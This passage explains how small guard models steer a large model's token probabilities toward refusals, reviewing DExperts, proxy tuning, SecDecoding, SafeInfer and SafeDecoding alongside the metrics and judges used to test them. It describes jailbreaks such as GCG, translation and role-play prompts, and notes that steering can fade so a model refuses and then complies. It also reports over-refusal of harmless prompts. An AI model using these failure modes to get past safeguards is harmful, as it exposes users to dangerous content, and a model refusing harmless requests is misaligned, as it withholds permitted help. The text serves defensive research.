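# Small guard models that steer a large model's token choices

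## How a language model picks its next token, and where safety can be added

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. Companies that offer such models to the public want them to turn down some requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon, and answer the rest. They usually train the model to refuse, check its text with a second model that can block it, or do both.

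A small guard model can instead steer the large model while it is producing an answer. The guard is either a much smaller safety model or a small network attached to the large one. It runs beside the large model and makes some next words more likely and others less likely, which leads to a different answer. The guard doesn't write the answer itself or veto it. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this safety-guided decoding and distinguishes it from the more familiar arrangement, in which a small model filters the large model's inputs and outputs.

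### From scores to a word

The pieces are called tokens. They are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes one raw score per token, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

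p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A logit is therefore the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant shared by all tokens, so adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. Adding 2 to a single logit multiplies that token's probability by e², about 7.4, before the softmax rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Most steering methods work by multiplying token probabilities in this way.

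At this point the model has only a list of probabilities for the next token. Aboulalaâ compares the last step, picking the token, to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token's probability. The most likely token has the longest piece, so it gets picked most often, but not every time.

Most systems adjust the token probabilities before sampling from them. A temperature setting divides all the logits by a number T. Values below 1 make likely tokens more likely, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, typically 0.9 to 0.95. Greedy decoding skips random sampling and always takes the most probable token. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new logits from the extended text. An early token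 can therefore matter a great deal, because every later probability depends on it.

### Weights, tokens, text

Developers can add safety at three points in this process. Refusal training changes the large model's weights, the billions of numbers from which it computes its logits, so that "Sorry" becomes a likely token when the request is harmful. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes how each token is chosen. Developers can also leave both alone and use a classifier to label the text safe or unsafe and block it if unsafe.

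These categories overlap somewhat. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that act on the output probabilities from methods that shift the model's internal activations. Shifting activations, known as activation steering, also changes which token comes next, but it requires access to the network's internals.

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the answer can realistically start with only three tokens: "Sure", "Sorry" or "The". The guard lowers the logit of "Sure" by 2, raises that of "Sorry" by 2 and leaves "The" unchanged. A number called the steering strength multiplies these changes before they are added to the large model's logits.

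| Token | Large model alone | Guard adds | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | −2 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | +2 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| "The" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

At strength 1, the 0.70 for "Sure" shrinks by a factor of e² to 0.095, the 0.20 for "Sorry" grows by the same factor to 1.478, and "The" stays at 0.10. Dividing each value by their sum, 1.673, gives the new probabilities. Systems differ mainly in where the guard's numbers come from. Some take them from the difference between two small models, others from an estimate of how likely the finished answer is to be safe.

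At strength 1, the model still opens with "Sure" in about one answer in eighteen, so a user who asks the same question twelve times has roughly an even chance of seeing it at least once. Some sampling settings would remove that chance. Greedy decoding would give "Sorry" every time, and top-p sampling at 0.9, applied after the guard's changes, would keep "Sorry" and "The" and drop "Sure". But if the system cut the list down to the single most probable token before applying the guard's changes, only "Sure" would be left, and no change to the logits could restore "Sorry".

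An output classifier would do nothing at this step. The large model would start with "Sure" seven times in ten and might write several hundred tokens of instructions before the classifier labeled the text unsafe and the system replaced it with a stock refusal. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, describe the simplest form of this kind of gate, using a classifier that reads the user's request. If the label is "safe", the large model answers as usual. Otherwise, a fixed refusal replaces the answer. They argue that such a gate refuses too much when it is tuned to a stricter policy than the one the large model follows. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, add that blocking does not determine what the system should write instead. A streaming classifier, which checks the text as it appears, wastes fewer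 tokens but doesn't determine this either.

The classifier has one advantage, which is that it has access to the text it evaluates. "Sure" is harmless in itself, so a guard that lowers its probability on the first step has to rely on the prompt alone. Such a guard can steer the model away from a safe answer or fail to prevent a harmful one.

Intervening early still makes sense because, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, refusal training changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer and leaves later ones close to what they were before training. They call this shallow alignment. As a result, a model that has opened with a refusal will usually stay safe, while one that has opened with "Sure, here's a detailed guide" will often go on to provide it.

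*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers the explanation that, once a refusal has begun, the remaining tokens are so predictable that the model learns little from them during training.

If the first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses a harmful request, a guard can steer those tokens and then let the large model write the rest at full speed. In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this by mixing a small safety-trained model's probabilities into those of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without safety training. Steering three tokens raised refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, from 30.4% to 92.7%. Steering more than six tokens added only about four percentage points on a slightly larger pool of requests.

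The same finding shows a risk for systems built this way. According to *SafeThinker* (2026), the probabilities drift back towards their state before safety training once the opening is past, so a model may refuse briefly and then resume the harmful answer. The effect of safety training is not always concentrated in the opening, however. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the request before committing to an answer, in which the effect spreads across the whole assessment and peaks near the decision.

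### What the tests count

Papers on steering report some mix of four measures, each of which can mislead on its own: how often attacks succeed, how often the model refuses harmless requests, how well it still does ordinary tasks, and how much its answers differ from what it would have written without steering.

**Attack success rate** is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. With n requests and a judge J that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the rate is the sum of J over the requests, divided by n. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of J.

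The simplest judge of whether an attack succeeded is a list of refusal phrases. If the answer contains one of them, it counts as a refusal; otherwise the attack counts as a success. This judge counts an answer as a refusal even if it opens with "I'm sorry" and then gives the instructions anyway, a pattern that Chawla and colleagues found in some unsteered models. Their own list has 22 phrases, including the single words "illegal" and "harmful", so a full set of instructions with a note that the activity is illegal would also count as a refusal. This matters especially for steering, because a guard that acts only on the opening of an answer can easily produce a refusal phrase without stopping the model from giving the instructions.

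Keyword judges also make the opposite error, counting harmless answers as unsafe. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreaks (prompts reworked to get past a refusal) against three openly available models. One jailbreak translated each request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword judge, but 2.7% of the time according to a judge model that scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers reviewed 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Gibberish causes a similar error because it neither refuses a request nor helps with it. This largely explains why, on one set of harmful requests, Chawla and colleagues' keyword list rated 15.0% of unsteered Llama-3.1-8B's answers as safe, while the benchmark's official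 judge rated 49.1% as safe.

A judge model, a second language model that reads the request and the answer and labels the pair, is generally the better choice, but its accuracy also varies. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of an answer could increase the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 0.24. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges are less accurate on the distorted text that attacks tend to produce, and on models and defences they weren't validated on. They are probably less accurate on steered text too, since steering tends to change style. The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rule-based judge put attack success at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

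The number of attempts also affects how often an attack succeeds. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the success rate averaged over attempts from the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a 1% success rate per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts.

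Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to a safety-trained Llama 2 model. A judge model found no harmful answers when each request was sent once, but at least one for half of the requests when each was sent 100 times at an ordinary temperature. The setup was small, and an informal check by hand put the figure nearer 42%, but a defence that works by lowering probabilities will probably also weaken under repeated sampling.

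**Over-refusal** is the refusal of harmless requests. It has to be reported alongside attack success, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score. The standard test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 contrasting prompts that are unsafe. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a process", which is routine computer administration. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model trained to give a fixed refusal refused 9.2% of the safe prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones.

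OR-Bench is a larger collection with the same purpose as XSTest. Both are somewhat dated. In tests for *ORFuzz* (2025), three of five models refused none of the safe XSTest prompts, so a guard could make a model somewhat more prone to refuse safe requests without changing its score. People also disagreed about which OR-Bench prompts are harmless. Depending on the prompt, between 5% and 97.5% of them found a supposedly benign one toxic. Both tests count only refusals, so an answer that complies but has become vague or evasive under steering scores as a success.

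**Task accuracy** is meant to catch that kind of damage. Researchers usually measure it on GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic (*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, 2026). Scoring is simple because the final number is either right or wrong. But arithmetic problems are unlikely to trigger a safety guard, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that the guard does no damage on medical or legal questions, where harmless and harmful requests look alike. Small differences in score also mean little, because half a percentage point is six or seven problems.

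*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four small models for contamination and found signs of memorised text in 21.2% to 78.1% of GSM8K samples, depending on the model. It found none in a variant that kept the same problems but redefined the arithmetic operators. A model may well still produce a memorised solution under steering that would disrupt fresh reasoning, though the experiment did not test this.

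**Similarity to the unsteered answer** is the most direct measure of how much steering changes an answer. Einbinder and colleagues generate one answer with steering and one without, convert each into a vector with a small text-embedding model, and take the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. They are concerned about unnecessary interventions, where the guard changes an answer that would have been safe anyway and may make it less helpful, less coherent or worse in style.

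A single average hides this, because the steered answer to a harmful request should be different, so they also report safe and unsafe outputs separately. Even then the measure is coarse. Two unsteered answers to the same prompt will differ because tokens are sampled at random, and an embedding may barely change when one paragraph of medical advice differs from another only in giving the wrong dose.

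## Steering by the difference between two small models

In the example with "Sure" and "Sorry", the guard's numbers of −2 and +2 were assumed. A real system has to compute a number for every token in the vocabulary at every step. A common way is to run two small models that differ mainly in a single trait and subtract one model's scores from the other's.

### Origins in toxic text, 2019 to 2021

Researchers first built these methods for a different problem. Models such as GPT-2 continued text rather than answering requests, and they sometimes continued an innocent sentence with abuse.

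The earliest of the three main systems, PPLM, used a classifier instead of a pair of models. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) attached a tiny classifier to GPT-2, in some cases a single layer with about a thousand parameters. At each token, PPLM estimates how likely the text is to have the desired trait, then works backwards through the network to find which change to GPT-2's internal state would raise that likelihood. It makes the change in three to ten small steps before picking a token. It also keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones, because text optimized only for the classifier soon becomes unrealistic. PPLM is a form of activation steering, and it is very slow, taking 3.1 seconds per token on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, compared with 0.06 seconds without steering.

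Those timings come from *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), which leaves the large model's internals unchanged. The researchers trained one small language model on comments that began with the label "toxic" or "non-toxic". During generation, the small model runs twice on the same text, once under each label, which gives two probabilities for every possible next token. Bayes' rule turns each pair into an estimate of how likely the text is to be non-toxic if that token comes next. The system then multiplies the large model's probability for the token by a power of that estimate. GeDi needs only two runs of the small model per step, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each of tens of thousands of candidate tokens. Steered generation took 0.095 seconds per token.

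DExperts, the third system, gave the method its lasting form. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate small models and dropped Bayes' rule. Both began as copies of GPT-2. One, the expert, had further training on about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments, and the other, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 toxic ones. The steered probabilities are

p(v) = softmax( z(v) + α · (z⁺(v) − z⁻(v)) )

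where z is the large model's logit for token v, z⁺ the expert's, z⁻ the anti-expert's, and α the steering strength. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies the large model's probability for each token by (p⁺/p⁻)^α and rescales. The DExperts toxicity tests used α = 2. At that strength, a token with a probability of 2% under the expert and 4% under the anti-expert drops to a quarter of its weight. A token that is equally likely under both keeps its weight.

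### Why subtraction isolates the trait

A model trained on toxic comments also picks up the length, slang and common topics of online comments. Using the anti-expert's scores alone to steer the large model away from toxic text would steer it away from those traits too. The expert has learned the same traits from the same collection of comments, so subtracting the anti-expert's logits from the expert's largely cancels them, along with everything the two models still share from their original training. The result mostly reflects the difference between the toxic and non-toxic comments.

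The cancellation is only approximate, because a neural network's scores need not split cleanly into a part for style and a part for toxicity. It also depends on how well the two training sets match. If the toxic comments were mostly about football and the clean ones mostly about cooking, the guard would steer the large model away from football.

A test in *GeDi* demonstrates the cancellation. Krause and colleagues trained a small model on movie reviews labelled positive or negative and had it continue the openings of book chapters in a positive tone. Human raters thought that 55% to 61% of the results resembled movie reviews, depending on how the model was trained. When the researchers instead used the contrast between the same model's predictions under the two labels to steer GPT-2, only 2% of the results resembled movie reviews, and the raters also found the text more positive.

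The DExperts experiments support the same conclusion. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and used Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, to check whether at least one was toxic.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no steering | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 51.8% | 32.6 |
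| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, large pair | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| DExperts, small pair | 11.8% | 38.2 |

Perplexity measures how unexpected the text is to a larger language model, so lower values usually mean more fluent text. The most informative result is in the third row, where a model with extra training on 1.4 million clean comments was hardly less toxic than GPT-2 when it wrote by itself, but was very effective when steering used the difference between its logits and another small model's. When the large model's own logits replaced the expert's, steering still worked fairly well, but the text became less fluent and more repetitive. The smallest guard models reduced toxicity as much as the largest, but the text was somewhat less fluent. They also need little data. Training on about 650 comments'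 worth of text, which took roughly three minutes on one GPU, was enough to match GeDi.

Every prompt in that experiment was harmless, though, and nobody was trying to make the model produce abuse. A second experiment in *DExperts* gives some idea of how well steering works when the prompt favors the unwanted output. With guard models trained on positive and negative film reviews, steered GPT-2 continued neutral prompts in a positive tone 94% of the time. The figure was 36% on prompts that GPT-2 alone had always continued negatively.

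To keep the text fluent, DExperts shortens the list of candidate tokens before it adds the guard's signal, so the guard can't restore a token that was removed, such as "Sorry" in the earlier example. This hardly matters for toxic continuations, because the list usually includes a harmless alternative, but it could matter a lot for a jailbroken model whose list has no token that could begin a refusal.

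### Proxy tuning, 2024

By 2024 developers were training large models to follow instructions and refuse some of them, and the same subtraction could transfer all of that training at once. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the chat version of Llama-2-7B as the expert and the untuned Llama-2-7B as the anti-expert. They added the difference between the two models' logits, at strength 1, to the logits of the untuned Llama-2-70B, leaving its weights unchanged. The method closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and its official chat version, averaged over five measures of knowledge, reasoning and safety.

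The safety test used ToxiGen to check whether a model would continue a list of hateful statements. With steering, the share of toxic answers fell from 67.4% to 0%. The steered model solved 32.0% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, compared with 9.6% without steering and 51.8% for the official chat model. On open-ended questions that invite common misconceptions, 92.3% of the steered model's answers were truthful, compared with 85.8% of the official model's.

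The small chat model also scored 0% by itself, which makes the steered model's 0% less impressive. The formula can be rearranged as z⁺ + (z − z⁻), which is the small chat model plus whatever the large model learned beyond its small untuned relative. The safety therefore comes from the small chat model, and the large model mainly contributes knowledge and skill. If the small chat model is unsafe on some inputs, the steered model probably will be too.

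In another proxy tuning experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the expert to end its answers to arithmetic problems with a particular string of symbols. The large models had no training in this format, yet under steering they used it in more than 99.7% of their answers. So a small pair can make a very unlikely token the most likely one, as a guard must when the large model is about to comply with a harmful request. Because the subtraction works token by token, the models must share a vocabulary or have some form of translation between their vocabularies.

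### The older methods on harmful requests, 2026

PPLM, GeDi and DExperts date from before jailbreaks were a concern, so their original results give little evidence of how they handle harmful requests. Chen and colleagues retested all three in 2026 on Llama-3.2-3B, using HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own judge model. They took 200 requests and made five versions of each with GCG, an attack that automatically searches for a string of tokens that gets a request past the model's refusal training. They capped answers at 512 tokens, and the judge assessed the content instead of looking for refusal phrases.

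| Method | Attack success rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.0% | 27.5% |
| PPLM | 48.5% | 47.0% |
| GeDi | 32.0% | 56.0% |
| Prefix tuning | 31.5% | 68.0% |
| DExperts | 29.0% | 66.5% |
| SVGT | 18.5% | 75.5% |

SVGT is Chen and colleagues' own system. It reads the large model's internal state and inserts a few artificial tokens for the large model to attend to, updating them as the answer develops. SVGT outperforms GeDi and DExperts, they argue, because those methods change token probabilities, which can favour or discourage particular words but only indirectly affects the meaning of the whole answer. They say PPLM fails because its changes to the internal state also disturb features unrelated to safety.

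The explanation for GeDi and DExperts is plausible, but no experiment in the paper isolates it, and one result counts somewhat against it. Prefix tuning also works inside the network, using artificial tokens that stay fixed, and it did slightly worse than DExperts. So the gap may have more to do with updating the guidance during the answer, or with how much effort went into each system. Chen and colleagues used the same training data and test for every method, but they were comparing their own design with other people's. Even so, a 2021 method for avoiding insults cut successful attacks by more than half, though more than a quarter of them still worked.

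### SecDecoding: steering only when the small models disagree

DExperts and proxy tuning steer with a fixed strength, so they change harmless answers as well as harmful ones. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the strength at every token.

Two preliminary experiments motivated the design. In the first, models had to begin their answers to 100 jailbreak prompts with a chosen word or two. When Qwen2-7B had to start with "I'm", attack success fell from 85% to 19%, which fits the finding that safety depends heavily on the first few tokens. The second experiment examined cases where models tuned to refuse harmful requests still complied. Even there, the tuning had raised the probability of words such as "Sorry", though not enough for the model to write them. Comparing the small model's probabilities before and after tuning can detect this increase, which its finished answer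 would not show.

The guard is again a pair of small models. One is left unchanged, and its twin is safety-tuned on just 54 examples: 36 harmful prompts with refusals and 18 harmless prompts with ordinary answers. The refusals come from a larger model of the same family. The harmless answers come from the small model itself, so the tuning should change its behavior on ordinary prompts very little. This is important because the system would treat any accidental difference between the twins as a safety signal. For each new token, the system then takes three steps.

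**Subtract.** Both small models process the prompt and the answer so far. The system subtracts the untuned model's logits from the tuned model's:

Δz = z(tuned) − z(untuned)

**Set the strength.** The system measures how much the twins disagree about a fixed list of "safety tokens", which come from typical refusals plus a few words of consent such as "Sure". The disagreement d is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for these tokens, leaving out any token that is very unlikely under both. The strength at token t is

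α(t) = α_base · (1 − exp(−β·d)) · exp(−γ·(t − 1))

The first factor sets the maximum steering strength. The second is zero when the two small models agree and approaches one as they diverge. The third shrinks with every token, so steering is strongest at the start of the answer.

The system multiplies the difference Δz by the strength α(t) and adds the result to the large model's logits z, giving z + α(t)·Δz. It then samples a token as usual. The safety tokens determine only the strength, but the shift applies to the whole vocabulary.

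The paper sets α_base to 10, β to 10 and γ to 0.05, which gives these strengths:

| Disagreement d | Token 1 | Token 10 | Token 50 | Token 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

A strength of 9.9 is much larger than the 2 used in DExperts or the 1 used in proxy tuning. If safety tuning raised the small model's logit for "Sorry" by 1 and left "Sure" unchanged, steering would multiply the odds of "Sorry" over "Sure" by about 20,000 at the first token, 2.4 at token 50, and 1.07 at token 100. So if the two small models' logits differ clearly at the start, that difference largely determines the opening, and the large model writes the rest.

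The system switches steering off once the strength drops below one millionth. With a constant disagreement of 0.5, that happens at token 324, but the effect is negligible long before then. The rule can also end steering early, because the strength is zero whenever the two small models agree completely on the safety tokens. Wang and colleagues say that ordinary generation then resumes. An answer that opens harmlessly might therefore switch off steering before its harmful part begins.

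The method could also steer the large model when safety is not at issue. A disagreement of only 0.05 between the two small models produces a steering strength of almost 4 at the first token. The list of safety tokens includes the comma and everyday words such as "can", "but" and "with", and the small models could disagree about these for reasons unrelated to safety.

### How close to zero?

The main experiment starts from 50 AdvBench requests, which the researchers disguised with several jailbreak methods, including GCG, translation into other languages, and hiding the request in a fictional scene. A separate public set of attack prompts brought the number of attacks to seven. Each model in the guard pair had 1.5 billion parameters for the Qwen2 family and 1 billion for Llama3.

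For three of the four large models, the researchers used versions from which other developers had removed much of the safety training. They did this for the Llama models because the originals already resisted most of the attacks. For Qwen2-72B, they lacked the computing power to attack the model directly, so they used an altered version and reused prompts built against Qwen2-7B. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the seven attacks. SafeDecoding, the closest competing method, steers with a safety-tuned copy of the large model.

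| Large model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B, safety training removed | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2-72B, safety training removed | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama3-70B, safety training removed | 90% | 71% | 12% |

Wang and colleagues describe these results as "near-zero attack success rates". That fits the two smaller models, but the averages for the larger ones obscure higher rates for some types of attack. On Qwen2-72B, 28% of the attacks using nested fiction succeeded, and on Llama3-70B, 26% of another type did.

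The biggest weakness is the test of whether an attack worked. SecDecoding capped each answer at 32 tokens and used a keyword judge. But the steering is strongest in those first 32 tokens, and many of the phrases on the judge's list are also on the list of safety tokens. The test therefore shows that steered answers nearly always begin like refusals, but not whether they stay refusals. By token 100 the steering has almost vanished, and a model without safety training has little else to stop it from going back to answering the request.

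The researchers noticed that the judge also counted some harmless answers as successful attacks, mainly confused answers to prompts that a rival defence had reworded. This makes those defences look worse than they were. SafeDecoding's 79% and 71% may also partly reflect poor settings, because the researchers did not have the computing power to tune it extensively.

The main averages also leave out DAN, a family of role-play prompts shared online, whose results are in an appendix. SecDecoding greatly reduced the success rate of these prompts, but 28% to 44% still worked, depending on the model. On both Qwen2 models, a defence that simply has the large model analyse the user's intention before answering did slightly better. The sample is also small, so even if none of 50 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%.

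Removing a large model's safety training makes the test demanding, because the large model then does little to resist attacks itself. It also overstates the improvement most developers would see. With the normal version of Qwen2-72B and a slightly different set of attacks, the average fell from 9% to 2%.

The paper also reports near-perfect results for GPT-3.5, but these are best ignored because four of the five rows in that table, including those for no defence and SecDecoding, repeat the Qwen2-7B figures exactly for all five attacks. This looks like a copying error.

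There is good evidence that a pair of very small models can make a much larger one begin its answer with a refusal, even when the larger one has lost most of its own safety training. Showing that attacks almost never succeed would require testing longer answers and using a judge that assesses their content.

### What SecDecoding costs in helpfulness

Wang and colleagues measured helpfulness in three ways. Just-Eval has a judge model score answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and depth. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. TruthfulQA, which they also used in multiple-choice form, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

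| Large model | Just-Eval | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 4.34 → 4.32 | 64.0 → 64.3 | 57.5 → 56.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 4.53 → 4.50 | 80.2 → 79.9 | 77.2 → 74.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 4.36 → 4.20 | 64.3 → 63.6 | 51.9 → 43.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 4.68 → 4.35 | 81.1 → 79.6 | 66.2 → 54.4 |

The paper prints a Just-Eval average of 3.795 for steered Llama3-8B, but the five scores behind it average 4.195, the figure used here.

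The Qwen2 models lost very little. The Llama models lost 9 and 12 points on TruthfulQA, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SecDecoding doesn't affect answers to harmless prompts. If the twins agree, the strength is zero and the answer can't change, so they must have disagreed on at least one question in nine for Llama3-70B's score to drop by 12 points. Perhaps tuning made the tuned twin respond more cautiously to questions about myths and conspiracy theories. Llama3-70B's depth score on Just-Eval also fell, from 4.45 to 3.77.

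SafeDecoding did worse on both models where the paper compares the two methods. On Llama3-8B, it averaged 2.74 on Just-Eval and scored 23.4 on MMLU, about what random guessing would give. A model with these scores hardly works, which is another reason to suspect that the SafeDecoding baseline was badly tuned.

For MMLU and TruthfulQA, the researchers used only the first token of each answer, the letter of the chosen option. Steering is strongest at that token, so these tests can show whether a guard interferes with harmless questions, but not whether it damages longer answers, for example by making an explanation vague halfway through. Just-Eval covers longer answers, but the paper has no over-refusal test such as XSTest, so it is unclear how often SecDecoding refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

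The researchers also varied the three settings α_base, β and γ. Attack success changed, but MMLU scores barely did. They attribute the stable MMLU scores to the adjustable steering strength, which stays low on harmless prompts. That is probably right for MMLU, but exam questions on ordinary school and university subjects are unlikely to make the two small models' predictions differ much. Repeating the experiment on TruthfulQA would have been a harder test.

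The researchers also found that the two small models disagreed most in the first few tokens and less as the answer went on, and they took this as a sign that the steering was moving the text in a safe direction. A simpler explanation may be that almost any language model, with or without safety tuning, will predict similar words after "I'm sorry, but I cannot". The two small models might also come to agree after a harmful opening, and then the guard would not steer the large model away from harm. The researchers acknowledge that the signal will also be weak or inconsistent if the small models don't recognise a disguised request as harmful.

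### SafeInfer: subtracting a deliberately unsafe model

SecDecoding's pair consists of an ordinary model and a safer one. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, in *SafeInfer*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, use a model that they made unsafe on purpose, by training it on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They combine this with activation steering. First, they compute a vector from examples of harmful questions with safe answers and add it to the large model's internal state. Then they adjust the token probabilities:

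p(safe) = p − λ · C

Here p is the large model's probability for a token after the first step, and λ is 0.99. C is the higher of the two models' probabilities for each token, rescaled to sum to one. Tokens that the large model favours more than the unsafe model does all lose the same proportion of their probability, so their order stays the same. Tokens that the unsafe model favours more lose a larger proportion.

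With GPT-4 as the judge, the rate of harmful answers to plain AdvBench requests fell from 20.0% to 2.7% on Llama-2-7B and from 65.0% to 21.5% on Mistral-7B. Most of the benefit came from the subtraction. On Llama-2, subtraction alone cut the rate to 1.9%, slightly better than the full system, while the activation vector alone cut it to 14.6%. The full system did better than subtraction alone when Llama-2 was tested on five other collections of harmful requests, so the vector seems to help.

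SafeInfer also resisted jailbreaks of the AdvBench requests. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded 7% of the time, down from 37%, and four other attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time. The refusal rate for harmless XSTest prompts rose only from 17.8% to 20.1%, whereas SafeDecoding raised it to 80.3%. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost unchanged under SafeInfer. The results on HarmEval, the researchers' own collection of harmful requests, are weaker evidence because the training examples for both steps also came from it.

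In SafeInfer, however, the guard is as large as the 7-billion-parameter model it protects, because Banerjee and colleagues built the guard, an unsafe model, from the same architecture. Anyone who runs the system also has to keep a model that readily answers harmful questions.

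## Using one small safe model to draft and correct the answer

SecDecoding, from Wang and colleagues, and proxy tuning both need a pair of small models. A single small guard would be simpler and could save time by drafting text for the large model to check. But a small model differs from a large one in ability as well as safety, and without a second small model to subtract, the difference in ability remains.

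### SafeDecoding, 2024

The earliest method of this kind avoided the problem by using a guard as capable as the model it protected. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked at token probabilities during successful jailbreaks. In their example, a GCG attack makes "Sure" by far the most likely first token for Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weak safety training. But "I", "Sorry" and "As", which can begin a refusal, are still among the most likely tokens, so a guard only has to raise their probabilities.

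Their guard is a safety-tuned copy of the large model. They collected 36 harmful requests, had the large model answer them, used GPT-4 to keep only the answers that refused, and trained the copy on those. During generation both models read the same text. The system takes the top k tokens from each, increasing k until the two lists share at least five tokens, and drops everything else. Each shared token then gets the score

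P(v) = p(v) + α · (p′(v) − p(v))

where p is the large model's probability, p′ is the copy's, and α is the steering strength, which they set to 3. DExperts adds differences between logits, but SafeDecoding adds differences between probabilities. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.70 in the large model and 0.10 in the copy, its score is 0.70 − 1.80 = −1.10. If "Sorry" has 0.20 and 0.85, its score is 0.20 + 1.95 = 2.15, so the answer opens with "Sorry". On a harmless request the two models nearly agree, the difference is close to zero, and the scores stay close to p.

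SafeDecoding steers only the first two tokens, and the large model writes the rest alone. On Vicuna, this cut the success rate of the GCG jailbreak from 100% to 4%, and none of the six jailbreaks tested worked more than 9% of the time. Those rates are based on keyword matching, but GPT-4 also rated the answers as less harmful. The score on MT-Bench, a test of general chat ability, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10.

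The main weakness comes from stopping after two tokens. In 31 of 250 answers, about one in eight, the model first refused and then complied, though Xu, Jiang and colleagues call these cases rare. A judge that only looks for keywords would miss them.

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested SafeDecoding and SecDecoding on larger and newer models, using seven jailbreaks. Some of these plant misleading steps in the model's reasoning.

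| Large model | Measure | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Attack success | 65% | 32% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | Refusals on XSTest | 1% | 20% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Attack success | 51% | 9% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Refusals on XSTest | 3% | 16% | 3% |

SafeDecoding still helped, though unevenly. On Qwen3-32B it stopped one jailbreak completely, but it only reduced the success rate of another, which tampers with the model's reasoning, from 86% to 80%. SecDecoding did much worse than in its own paper. It refused 42% of the harmless prompts on one model and gave no protection on the other. Xu, Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival system, so they may not have tuned these two as carefully as their own. Still, SecDecoding's original results don't carry over to new models without more work.

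### Why a much weaker guard breaks the formula

SafeDecoding needs a second, full-size copy of the model. Replacing that copy with a small safe model would reduce computation. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) tried this in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, using TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) to guard Llama2-13b-chat (13 billion), but no setting of the steering strength worked well.

Rearranging the formula helps to explain the result:

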